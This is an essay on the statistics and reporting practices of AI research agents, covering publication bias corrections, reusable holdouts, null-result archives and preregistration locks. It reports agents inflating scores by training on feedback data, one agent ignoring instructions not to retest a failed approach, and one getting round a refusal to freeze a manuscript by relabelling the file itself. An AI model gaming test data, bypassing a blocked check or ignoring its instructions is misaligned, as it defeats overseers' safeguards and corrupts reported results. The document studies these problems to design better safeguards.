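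The agents' scores were much more inflated when Bertran and colleagues let them read the feedback data and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on the feedback data was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. Calculations of how much luck inflates the best score assume that the agent only picks among scores. An agent that can train on the test examples can inflate its score far more.

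### Rosenthal's calculation when experiments are cheap

Rosenthal's fail-safe N is the number of hidden null results that would cancel a finding. To calculate it, he expressed each study's result as a Z score, the number of standard deviations by which the result exceeds the average expected if the effect doesn't exist. If there is no effect, the sum of the Z scores from k independent studies has a standard deviation of √k, so their combined Z score is ΣZ / √k.

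Adding N hidden studies that average zero leaves the sum unchanged but raises the divisor to √(k + N). The finding stops being significant at the 5% level when the combined score falls to 1.645:

ΣZ / √(k + N) = 1.645

Squaring both sides and solving for N gives

N = (ΣZ)² / 2.706 − k

For ten published studies with an average Z of 2, the sum is 20 and N is 400 / 2.706 − 10, or about 138. Rosenthal suggested treating a finding as safe if N exceeded 5k + 10, which is 60 here. A psychologist could reasonably doubt that colleagues had 138 failed studies in their drawers, but agents can produce that many quickly.

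| Source of experiments | Time to run 138 at the reported pace |
|---|---|
| TESS, 221 traced studies in about ten years | about 6 years |
| *Deep Researcher Agent*, one project | 5 to 10 weeks |
| Meta's ranking system | 4 days |
| Autoresearch, two-day run | 9 to 10 hours |
| Prime Intellect's agents | 5 hours |
| SkyPilot's agent with 16 processors | just over an hour |

Stronger findings don't solve the problem. For ten studies to survive 10,000 hidden null results, their average Z would have to be about 16.5.

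Satish Iyengar and Joel Greenhouse objected in 1988 that the hidden studies need not average zero. If an effect doesn't exist and journals publish the significant positive results, the remaining results average slightly below zero, at a Z of about −0.11. In the example, 59 such hidden results would cancel the finding, just under the 60 that Rosenthal thought safe. Testing a non-existent effect 200 times should produce about ten significant results with an average Z of 2.06, which almost exactly matches the example's published results. At the pace it kept over two days, autoresearch would run 200 experiments in 14 hours.

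The formula also assumes that the hidden studies tested the same effect as the published ones. This assumption fits an agent that repeats one experiment and keeps the lucky outcomes, as Fable 5 did in Epoch AI's test. The bird agent's nineteen other runs tested different changes, so they are not evidence against blurring. They still matter because the agent chose blurring from twenty changes, and the best-of-n calculation is the right way to account for that choice.

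### Funnel plots and p-curves

Scientists have other ways to look for a file drawer without seeing the unpublished studies. One is a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimated effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average and large ones should cluster near it, so the plot looks like a funnel. If researchers have left small studies with disappointing results unpublished, one corner of the funnel's wide end will be empty.

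A funnel plot needs studies of different sizes, but an agent's runs are often all the same size. Autoresearch runs every experiment for five minutes, and the bird agent scores every change on the same number of photographs. Each one's results would lie along a single line instead of forming a funnel. A paper that reports only the best run would contribute one point.

The p-curve, which Simonsohn and two colleagues proposed in 2014, uses only the significant results. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if no effect exists. When scientists test non-existent effects and publish whatever falls below 0.05, the published p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so about 20% of them are below 0.01. When the effects are real, a larger share is below 0.01.

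The p-curve works however many null results are missing, because when there is no real effect, the significant p-values are spread evenly whether scientists filed away 20 studies or 20,000. It should therefore work better than the fail-safe N if agents publish every significant result, but it fails if they publish only their best one. If each agent tests 20 useless changes, 28% of the best results that reach significance will have a p-value below 0.01. With 100 changes the figure is 64%, and with 1,000 it is almost 100%. A collection of such papers would look like strong evidence for real effects.

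### Which runs count as experiments

All these calculations need a count of experiments, and the same log can yield several counts. Li and colleagues' count of 1,097 candidates excludes 155 control runs and 2,798 attempts that failed or that the system retried, nearly always because of temporary faults in the computing infrastructure. VentureBeat cited an autoresearch user who said that 26 of 35 experiments in one night had failed or crashed. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) counts about 130 training runs that lasted at least five minutes and excludes misconfigured launches.

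A count of official training runs can also understate the number of experiments. In the training competition that Prime Intellect's agents entered, some agents experimented outside the official training script. *Prime Agent* (2026) reports, for example, that they tried out candidate methods on artificial data before starting a training run.

A workable test is whether the outcome of a run could have changed the claim in the paper. Applied to the bird agent, it gives these answers:

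| Run | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The program crashes before producing a score | No, because there was no result to choose |
| The agent stops a run early because its score looks poor | Yes, because a better score could have won |
| A trial on ten photographs checks that the code works | Only if the agent drops the change because of the score |
| The agent repeats a run with new seeds and reports the average of all of them | The whole set counts once |
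| The agent repeats a run with new seeds and reports the best | Every repetition counts |
| The agent reruns the original program for comparison | Yes, if it can pick the weakest rerun as the baseline |

The statistical corrections depend only on the runs scored on the data used to support the claim. An experiment on other data can change what the agent decides to test, and readers may want to know about it, but it does not give the agent another chance to get a lucky score on the test photographs.

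Some cases will remain doubtful, but the count doesn't have to be exact. If Meta's 1,097 candidates were all useless, the best would score 3.3 standard deviations above zero on average. Counting all 4,050 attempts would raise that only to 3.6.

### Correcting for a known count

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result must be significant at the 0.25% level instead of the 5% level, which requires about 2.8 standard deviations. With 1,000 tests, it requires about 3.9. The chance of one or more false positives is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

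The correction makes real effects harder to detect. A test that would detect an effect 80% of the time on its own would detect it only about 8% of the time after a correction for 1,000 tests. Getting back to 80% takes about 3.6 times as much data. The bird laboratory would need 3,600 photographs, which may be easy to collect, but a psychologist would need 3.6 times as many participants.

The Bonferroni correction also assumes that the list of tests was chosen without looking at the data, as in a plan written in advance. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents sometimes corrected their own results, but for a list of tests drawn up after seeing the data, and the corrections did not restore the nominal error rate.

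Their alternative uses the fact that an agent, unlike a scientist, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. They rerun the agent on random parts of the data and measure how much more often it chooses the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable. In one case the ratio was 2.42. Multiplying a p-value of 0.03 by that ratio would give about 0.07, which is no longer significant. The method works only if the agent describes its analysis accurately and chooses in much the same way on part of the data as on all of it.

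The m-value concerns the choice of analysis rather than the number of experiments. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) defines it as the probability that another defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. The paper used agents to generate thousands of analyses of one immigration dataset for about $100. Of the analyses by human researchers, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%. The m-value depends on which analyses the agents generate, and it does not measure whether the effect exists.

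An operator that keeps hundreds of changes may tolerate a few mistakes among them. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results that a method accepts. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg showed in 1995 how to keep it below a chosen level. For a level of 5%, their method sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 0.05 × i / n. It accepts every result up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

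Suppose the bird agent's two smallest p-values are 0.003 and 0.004, and the other eighteen are above 0.05. The Bonferroni limit is 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, so neither result is significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the second-smallest p-value with 0.005, so both results are significant. Its guarantee holds if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. The method needs every p-value, including those from failed experiments, so it cannot correct a paper that lists only successes.

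It also needs all the p-values at once, while an agent usually chooses its next experiment after seeing the last result. Online testing sets an error rate for each test as it arrives. One rule allows test number t an error rate of 0.05 / (t(t + 1)). These rates never add up to more than 5%, however long the agent continues, but the twentieth test needs a p-value below about 0.01%, and the thousandth below about 0.000005%. Less strict rules, such as the alpha-investing method that Dean Foster and Robert Stine published in 2008, increase the error rate available to later tests after each discovery.

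A related method suits an agent that keeps testing the same claim. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) describes POPPER, an agent system that designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis and reports the results as e-values. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when no effect exists. Multiplying the e-values of successive tests gives a running product that has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 when no effect exists. The agent can stop at any point without invalidating the result, but only if the product includes every test, even those with low e-values.

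### Reusing the same test data

Most of these corrections assume that the agent did not design its experiments around earlier results on the same data. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent breaks this assumption when it uses its scores on a test set to decide what to try next and then scores the new idea on the same set. The later ideas already reflect chance patterns in that set, and counting the tests correctly doesn't remove this effect.

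In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a solution called the reusable holdout. The researcher never sees the holdout data, and a program answers questions about it. If a model scores about the same on the training data and the holdout, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. If the two scores differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The program can answer a very large number of questions accurately before the budget runs out.

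The guarantee assumes that the holdout is a random sample of the relevant cases and that the researcher has no other access to it. Human scientists often have the holdout file on a laptop, whereas a harness can keep it away from an agent. The method may therefore be easier to enforce for agents than for people, although a public test set could have been in the language model's training data.

Bertran and colleagues tested a stricter version in which the agent learns only whether each model beats its previous best. On all eight datasets the agents did as well as agents that saw full scores. Limited feedback also limits the possible error. If the agent could have received M different sequences of answers and the test set has n examples, then with 95% probability the measured accuracy is within

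√(ln(2M / 0.05) / 2n)

of the true accuracy. With 50 submissions, 5,000 examples and a small adjustment for checking several models at once, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points by the seventh improvement. A sharper calculation can cut these margins by up to half.

Sun and colleagues' own method also tells the agent only which change, if any, it has accepted, and divides the 5% among all possible sequences of decisions. In the forest experiment, it accepted no false improvements and still gained 7.0 points. A plain Bonferroni correction also accepted none, although it has no guarantee when the test set is reused, but it gained only 2.4 points. When the researchers enlarged the test set from 2,000 to 10,000 examples, Bonferroni gained 6.9 points.

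An operator can avoid the counting problem by choosing a winner and testing it once on data that wasn't used to choose it. That test has the usual 5% chance of a false positive, whether the agent tried 20 changes or 10,000. New data may be scarce, so some systems use new random seeds instead. The framework in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures how much scores vary between seeds, then reruns the leading candidates on fresh seeds before crediting a gain. This guards against a lucky training run, but not against a test set that happens to contain easy photographs.

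A program can also score well because of chance details in how it was written. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write new programs for ideas that had already produced a winning program. The winning programs scored about 0.4 points higher on average than the new ones. The size of this advantage is uncertain, and in one analysis it nearly vanished when the researchers removed a single task. If the bird agent's gain came from a quirk of its code, rerunning that code would reproduce the gain every time, and the paper reporting it would wrongly attribute it to the blurred photographs.

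## Null results when writing them up costs almost nothing

Franco and colleagues found that researchers never wrote up most of their null results. Tomašev and colleagues attribute this partly to the time writing takes, which a scientist could spend on more promising work. An agent can write up a failed experiment automatically, quickly and cheaply.

The agent's records also make null results easier to write up. A scientist who returns to a failed experiment has to find the data, remember the reasons for each choice and explain them to readers. The bird agent's harness may already hold the code, settings and score of all nineteen losing runs, and a language model could turn them into a short report within minutes. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Last Human-Written Paper* that journals for negative results failed because documenting those results was extra work that nobody rewarded.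 When an agent does the research, they expect that a second program could document the whole process at negligible extra cost.

Making null results easier to write up may not be enough to get them reported. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts without a single null statement had been falling, but it rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which gave scientists easy help with writing. The trend doesn't prove that language models caused the rise, and some papers may report null results only in the main text. Still, it suggests that writing time was not the main obstacle for people. With agents, too, somebody probably has to ask for null results or reward them.

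### Arguments for publishing agents' failures

Lee argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that language models make published failures more useful, partly because a model can search far more reports than a person can read. A scientist planning an experiment could ask a model whether anyone had already tried the idea, if failed attempts had been published. Lee also argues that training on failures would correct models' overestimates of how often experiments succeed and help automated reviewers spot flawed work.

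Lee has not tested these claims, but proposes an experiment in which models would predict the outcomes of completed clinical trials, with and without records of related failures. The essay also cites a chemistry study in which training on failed reactions improved a model's predictions. The training argument is weaker for agents' reports than for scientists', because it rests partly on a shortage of human-written text. Lee warns that models can deteriorate when trained on model-written text. Agents' reports might still add information if the experiments were real, because the outcomes would come from running code rather than from a model's guesses.

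Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned with waste. If many agents run on similar models and read the same papers, they are likely to have the same ideas, and each may spend resources discovering the same dead end. A hundred laboratories could each ask a copy of the bird agent for a better training method, and many of the copies might test the same twenty changes.

How similar agents' ideas are seems to depend on the model. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, cite a study in which about 95% of 4,000 ideas generated by a language model were duplicates. But Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed hypotheses as varied as those of human authors, while models without this step proposed unusually similar ones.

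Repeating failed work could be expensive. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. Shared records of failures could save only part of that, because somebody has to try each failed approach the first time.

### Whether agents learn from recorded failures

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) tested whether one agent can benefit from another's failures. A separate agent wrote a short record of each failed attempt. The next agent had to accept or reject that record, giving reasons, before designing its own experiment.

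Agents solved 31.6% of a set of scientific programming tasks at the first attempt, the same share when they started afresh without a record, and 36.8% with one failure record. If there were 38 tasks, which would fit these percentages, agents solved only two more with the record. The difference was larger in a case study on equations that describe how waves and currents interact. Agents solved none of three new problems without records, one with records of earlier successes, and all three with records of earlier failures. Three problems are too few to show how large the benefit usually is.

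Failure records can also discourage an agent from trying something better. Liu and colleagues gave one agent a conventional paper about each of five RE-Bench tasks, and gave another the same information plus a record of earlier agents' failures. The agent with the record made useful progress sooner on all five tasks. On one, it found a good approach after 9 minutes, while the agent without the record needed more than six hours. But the agent with the record finished behind on two tasks. In one of these, it kept to a design that the record recommended, while the other agent thought of compressing the input data, which nothing in the record had suggested.

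When Liu and colleagues repeated those two tasks with an older model, the agent with the failure record did better on both. A less capable agent may gain more from advice because it has fewer good ideas to give up. Tomašev and colleagues cite these results to warn that an agent should not treat an earlier failure as final.

Some agents have the opposite problem and ignore the records. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that trained a model for 100 passes through the data in at least six runs, although its instructions stated that this failed and told it not to retest it. The paper reports that the agent justified such repeats by deciding that the context was different this time. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that each built the same two software features within 13 minutes, although they shared notes. In one case, the second agent had read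 the shared log only at the start of its session, before the first had submitted anything.

### A society that gave null results equal credit

*A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, describes a research community in which null results earned agents as much credit as positive ones. Ahmad and Schmidgall work at alphaXiv, which runs a website for discussing scientific papers. Maier (2026) summarises the study's design and findings in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

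For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server, where they posted papers without waiting for a journal. The community began with one laboratory and grew to five, then 35. People chose the research topics and supplied the hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

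The agents wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they created. Most of their experiments trained or examined fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

About 212 of the studies, or 22.6%, reported support for their main hypothesis. Other agents cited negative results as often as positive ones. Of the TESS studies that Franco and colleagues traced, published or not, 41% had strong results. The measures differ, and agents may have tested less promising hypotheses, but many null results did reach the agents' public record. The figures do not show whether every null result was written up, because an agent could have run several experiments and reported one. The ledger would not show the others, since it starts from the numbers in the papers.

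In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents also corrected themselves in public before publication. They made 32 corrections in all, often within hours of announcing a result.

The equal-credit rule may not explain all of this, because Maier describes no comparison group that worked under a different rule. The agents could also write papers with little effort and post them to a server instead of waiting for a journal's approval. Either condition might have led them to publish null results without any change in credit. A comparison of the periods before and after the rule would also be hard to interpret, because the number of laboratories was growing.

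The equal citation rates are also weaker evidence than they seem. Chains of citations, in which one study cites another that cites a third, were no longer than a random baseline would predict, so agents may have cited null results without building on them.

A direct test would randomly assign laboratories to receive either equal credit for all results or extra credit for positive ones, and then compare their papers with the run logs. This should be feasible, since the organisers ran controlled trials on another question and found that agents who could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring.

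Asaria and colleagues remove the penalty for null results in a different way. In their society of about ten thousand agents, credit is a computing budget, and review panels award it to proposals before anyone knows the results. A laboratory therefore loses no credit if its experiment fails. Its reputation might still suffer, because the researchers have not settled whether a well-run null result should count as a success. They have also not yet compared their society with other ways of organising agents.

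### When a null result is weak evidence

Publishing a null result helps other researchers only if they can tell what it means. In the alphaXiv society, 552 abstracts reported null results, and 68% of them presented a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. Such a result shows only that chance could plausibly explain the data. A real effect may still exist, especially if the test was small.

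Agents in the society also mistook technical faults for findings. In one case they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, and interpreted them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

The bird agent could report that "blurring made no difference" for several unrelated reasons:

| Reason for the null result | What happened | How a reader could check |
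|---|---|---|
| Blurring does not help | The program learned from blurred photographs and gained nothing | Repeat the experiment with more photographs |
| The test was too small | Blurring helped, but chance hid the gain | Look at the range of gains the data allow |
| The code was faulty | The program kept loading the original photographs | Inspect the files that the program read |
| The infrastructure failed | The harness counted missing answers as wrong ones | Count the errors separately |

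Other laboratories can learn about blurring only from the first of these. Lee makes a similar distinction between experiments that used a flawed method, sound experiments that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which happened. The agent that writes Wang's records must also state whether the method failed or only its implementation. The agent may classify the failure wrongly, but a reader at least knows what to check.

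An agent can also get a null result because it settled on a poor approach too early. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, even though the researchers had told them to explore for a minimum amount of time first. A null result of this kind doesn't show whether a better approach would have worked.

### How a small test misses a real effect

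A test's power is the chance that it detects a real effect. Suppose blurring raises the bird program's accuracy by 2 percentage points, and the agent scores the old and new programs on the same photographs. As in the earlier example, suppose one program is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the photographs.

With 1,000 photographs, the difference between the two scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of about one point. A difference must be at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero to be significant at the 5% level, which here means a gain of about 2 points. The true gain is 2 points, so the measured gain will fall below the threshold about half the time.

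If the agent saves time by using 200 photographs, the programs differ on 20 of them, so the standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5 photographs, which is 2.2 points. The measured gain must now reach 4.4 points. Chance must therefore add 2.4 points to the true gain, which happens only 14% of the time. In the other 86% of tests, the agent gets a null result for a change that works.

How much should a null result change a reader's mind? Suppose that before the test, the reader thinks blurring is equally likely to add 2 points or to do nothing. If blurring does nothing, the test gives a null result 95% of the time. After a null result from 200 photographs, the chance that blurring works is therefore

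0.86 × 0.5 / (0.86 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.47

The reader has learned almost nothing. Larger tests are more informative:

| Photographs in the test | Power to detect a 2-point gain | Chance that blurring works after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 34% |
| 2,000 | 81% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 99% | less than 1% |

An agent that concludes from 200 photographs that blurring has no effect makes the same mistake found in the 68% of abstracts. Even a thousand such reports would rule out few ideas.

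Bao and colleagues avoided this mistake in their own study by using equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The bird laboratory might decide that only a change of at least 2 points matters. If the agent measures no difference on 1,000 photographs, the test's 90% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to +1.6 points, and the agent can report that any effect is probably smaller than 2 points. With 200 photographs, the interval runs from −3.7 to +3.7, and the agent can report only that the test was inconclusive.

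If a bug makes the program keep loading the original photographs instead of the blurred ones, testing more photographs will only narrow the interval around zero and make the false conclusion look better supported. The agent can check for faulty code by including a positive control, a case where it already knows the answer. For example, it could run the same code with another change that reliably raises accuracy by about 2 points. If the test misses that gain, readers have no reason to trust its null result for blurring. The agent should also check that the program loaded the blurred photographs, because a control that uses a different change might not reveal that bug.

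### Archives that agents can fill cheaply

Null-result journals were hard to fill when each paper took a scientist weeks of unrewarded work. Agents could fill an archive in days, and Chauhan proposes using null-result databases to train and guide AI scientists. Tomašev and colleagues cite Chauhan's estimates as confirmation that current systems favour positive findings. An archive would be useful even if models had no such bias, because researchers could use it to avoid wasted work.

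Companies may still keep their failures to themselves. Tomašev and colleagues cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's paradox that a buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and has no reason to pay after seeing it. If a company announces that a molecule failed as a catalyst, its competitors learn the most useful part for free.

One proposed solution is a registry of hashes. A laboratory would publish a hash of each experiment's settings, and an agent planning the same experiment could find the match without learning the result, then pay for the details. This requires everyone to describe experiments in the same way. If one laboratory blurs its photographs by 2 pixels and another by 2.1, the hashes will not match, even though the first laboratory's result would probably interest the second.

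Paying for null results also creates a reason to manufacture them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents might run meaningless experiments to collect fees, or report false failures to steer rivals away from promising ideas. They suggest that laboratories put down a deposit and lose it if an audit finds fabricated or worthless data. Wealthy laboratories could more easily afford to tie up money this way.

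Even honest reports can overwhelm readers. Wang's failure records averaged roughly 300 tokens per failed attempt, so a language model could easily read the 58 records in the wave study's archive. At that length, records of the 10,000 runs by Prime Intellect's agents in one two-week project would total about three million tokens. An agent would have to search such an archive instead of reading it all, and the search could miss a relevant failure or return hundreds of near-duplicates.

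Many of the records might also interest nobody else. The largest group of studies in the alphaXiv society concerned continual learning, or how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Most of these studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built. A null result from such an environment saves other researchers little work if none of them use it.

Asaria and colleagues have already seen how submissions can flood an institution when writing takes little effort. One small call for research proposals in their society drew close to a hundred, and they are considering application fees, limits for each laboratory and a quick screening before full review. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes another approach at MoltJournal, a preprint server for agents. Agents earn the right to publish there by reviewing other papers,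 and an editor must judge their reviews adequate.

Submission fees and limits could cause null results to go unreported again, even though writing them up now takes little effort. If the bird laboratory may submit only one report a month, it will probably choose the successful change and leave out the nineteen null results. An archive could instead accept every null result and recommend some above others. It could rank first the reports that include the smallest effect the test could reliably detect, a successful positive control, and the name of the model that did the work. The model matters because a stronger agent may succeed where a weaker one failed. Anyone could still combine the 200-photograph test with other small tests, but a search for whether blurring works would return the 5,000-photograph test first.

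## Preregistration, Registered Reports and registries for agents

An archive of null results holds only what people or agents choose to submit. Preregistration puts the plan on record before anyone knows the results, so readers can see if researchers later drop the study or change its main question.

### Heart trials before and after registration

The United States opened a public registry of clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and within a few years leading medical journals required registration for publication. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements from before and after this change, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main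 outcome, and none were registered in advance. The 25 later trials were all registered before publication, and only two (8%) found a benefit.

Heart trials measure many outcomes, and registration requires researchers to name the main one in advance. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have reported a success in almost half the trials, close to the earlier 57%. Registration seems to have reduced selective reporting within studies. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so unpublished studies can't explain much of the difference.

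Other things changed around 2000, and the comparison can't separate their effects from that of registration. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely explanation. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the agency had become more involved in running the trials. Registration's role is also in doubt because 18 of the 25 registered trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list were first funded before the registry opened, some of them seven or more years before. Their researchers must have registered studies that were already under way.

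### Accepting a paper before its results

Reviewers of a Registered Report first assess the question, the methods and the analysis plan. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. When the study is finished, reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and whether the evidence supports their conclusions.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

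Authors chose which format to use, so the difference in success rates between Registered Reports and ordinary papers may not all be due to the format. Researchers who know that a journal will publish their results may test riskier ideas, and Registered Reports may attract people who would have reported null results anyway. These explanations could account for a low success rate among Registered Reports, but they don't make the 96% rate in ordinary papers believable. Even if every hypothesis in those papers were true, the tests would have to detect 96% of real effects to reach that rate.

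### Departures from the plan

No journal enforces ordinary preregistration. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined 38 plans behind articles that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They couldn't properly check 11 of the plans, because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan for four, and the other seven lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis.

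Of the 27 studies that could be checked, two followed their plans and one disclosed every change. The other 24 did not fully disclose at least one change, most often to the analysis (13 studies) or to the rules for excluding data (12). Some changes were probably harmless, and the researchers who ran these studies were among the first in psychology to try preregistration. But *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found a similar problem in another field. Only four articles, 28% of the sample, either kept to the plan or disclosed all their changes.

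A plan therefore helps only if somebody compares it with the paper, which is slow. Claesen and colleagues found that authors often changed their terms between the two, for example using "racial prejudice" in one and "racial bias" in the other.

### Locking the test data until the plan is fixed

Registries usually have to rely on human researchers' word that the plan came before the results. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for researchers who use AI agents as subjects in behavioural experiments. The template includes a statement for researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data, but Vaccaro acknowledges that this does not guarantee compliance.

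A harness can enforce the order of events, because an agent can use only the data that the harness gives it. For the bird agent, the procedure could work like this:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Explore | The agent tries its twenty changes on development photographs, while the test photographs stay out of its reach |
| 2. Plan | The agent chooses blurring and writes down the expected gain, the number of photographs and random seeds, and the statistical test |
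| 3. Lock | The harness hashes the plan and the code and sends the hashes to an outside service, which records the time |
| 4. Test | Once the service confirms receipt, the harness runs the locked code on the test photographs |
| 5. Report | A program applies the planned test and enters the outcome in a public registry, whether or not accuracy rose |

If the agent changes the plan, the harness keeps the old version and records the reason. If the change comes after step 4, the analysis becomes exploratory, so it can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm one.

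Human researchers who study AI agents already use parts of this procedure. The software behind *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents a simulated year of experiments they cannot undo, would not start the main run unless 167 locked files matched their recorded hashes. The researchers left the preregistration documents out of the lock and recorded their hashes afterwards, so the software would have detected a change to the code but not to the written hypotheses.

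Who holds the record also matters, because a laboratory with private plans could write ten and later show only the one that matched the results. *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) calls its privately time-stamped plans a "local prospective lock" and reserves the word "preregistration" for public records held by a third party. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) used third-party records for two of its experiments. Before the first call to a model, the researchers hashed all the materials, submitted the hashes to four public time-stamping servers and deposited the files with the Open Science Framework, a public research repository.

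The operator still controls the harness and could look at the test photographs before the agent writes its plan. To rule this out, an outside body would have to hold the photographs and run the locked code.

### An agent that had to accept its own plan

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026), by the developer IdeaHorizon, describes a research platform that will not start an experiment without a frozen plan and that compares the experiment's settings with the plan before anything runs.

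The developers built these locks because instructions had not been enough. In one project, the software refused to freeze a manuscript that had not passed review. The agent then saved the manuscript again with a label marking it as frozen, and recorded that it had done so because the proper tool had refused. The platform now blocks this workaround.

In August 2026 the platform ran a study overnight with nobody present. The agent used simulation to estimate the critical temperature of the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet for which the exact value is known. The prediction in the plan was that the estimate would fall within two standard errors of that value, and the plan also specified how to weight the data. The estimate was 2.8 standard errors away, so the agent reported that its hypothesis had failed. An unweighted analysis would have put the estimate 1.17 standard errors away,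 and without the frozen plan the agent could have switched to that analysis and reported success.

The exact answer is a mathematical result, so the failure suggests a flaw in the simulation or its estimated error, or bad luck. The lock kept the agent from choosing the more flattering analysis, but it could not show whether the planned analysis was better. The developers also selected this study as an illustration and ran no comparison without the lock. A proper trial would give the same agent the same questions with and without a lock, and count how often its reports departed from its original plans.

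The platform's records also show how an automatic check can go wrong. When the software required a numerical threshold for a historical question with nothing to measure, the agent made up a rule that a 30-year gap would weaken the hypothesis and a 20-year gap would refute it. In another project, the agent reported that it had met 11 of its 12 registered conditions, but it had added a prefix to each condition's label, so the program found no matches and counted zero. Software can compare a plan with a report much faster than Claesen and colleagues could, but it needs the labels to match exactly and doesn't check whether a threshold is meaningful.

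Registered Reports could help with meaningless thresholds, because reviewers judge the plan before the experiment, and they might also notice that a test on 200 photographs is too small. The promise of publication matters less to an agent, which has no career to protect, so a reward that doesn't depend on the result would have to replace it. Agents also weaken the format's safeguard against submitting a finished study as a plan. Reviewers usually ask for changes to the design, which would require a psychologist to collect the data again, but an agent could repeat the experiment with the changes in an afternoon.

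### Trial runs before registration

A researcher can defeat preregistration by running the experiment first and registering whatever worked. Vaccaro shows how widely results can vary in experiments on language models, using anchoring as the example. Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, with different models, prompts and rules for handling outliers, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse, so a researcher could have tried many versions and registered a convincing one.

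The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from trying many versions. Researchers using the template therefore report how many prompts and models they tried before registering. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie about this. An agent's harness could fill in these counts from the run log, provided that the agent could not run experiments anywhere else.

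Trial runs are harmless if the final test uses different data, no matter how many changes the agent tries first. They become a problem when the agent can try out the final test beforehand.

Simulations are especially easy to rehearse, because the random seed determines the data. An agent that knows the seed can run the experiment before registering it and see the exact results. *SlowLab* published a hash in advance that concealed its main seed and prevented a later switch to another one. But researchers who choose their own seed could try several before committing to one. It would be safer for an outside service to draw the seed after the agent has locked its plan.

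### Benchmarks whose results are already public

Many agents work on public benchmarks, and an agent's training data may include published results on them. If papers already report that blurring helps on a well-known set of bird photographs, the agent can register that prediction before its own experiment and confirm it on the same set, even though the evidence existed before the plan was registered.

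*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a way to limit p-hacking in studies that use a language model to produce or label their data. The researchers settle their procedure using current models, commit to it, and list which future models would be eligible. They then run the final analysis on the first eligible model released. Because that model doesn't exist yet when they commit, they can't try out different procedures on it beforehand. The protection is partial. Some of the configurations in the paper's tests carried over from one model to the next, so a prompt that produces a misleading result on a current model may do the same on a later one.

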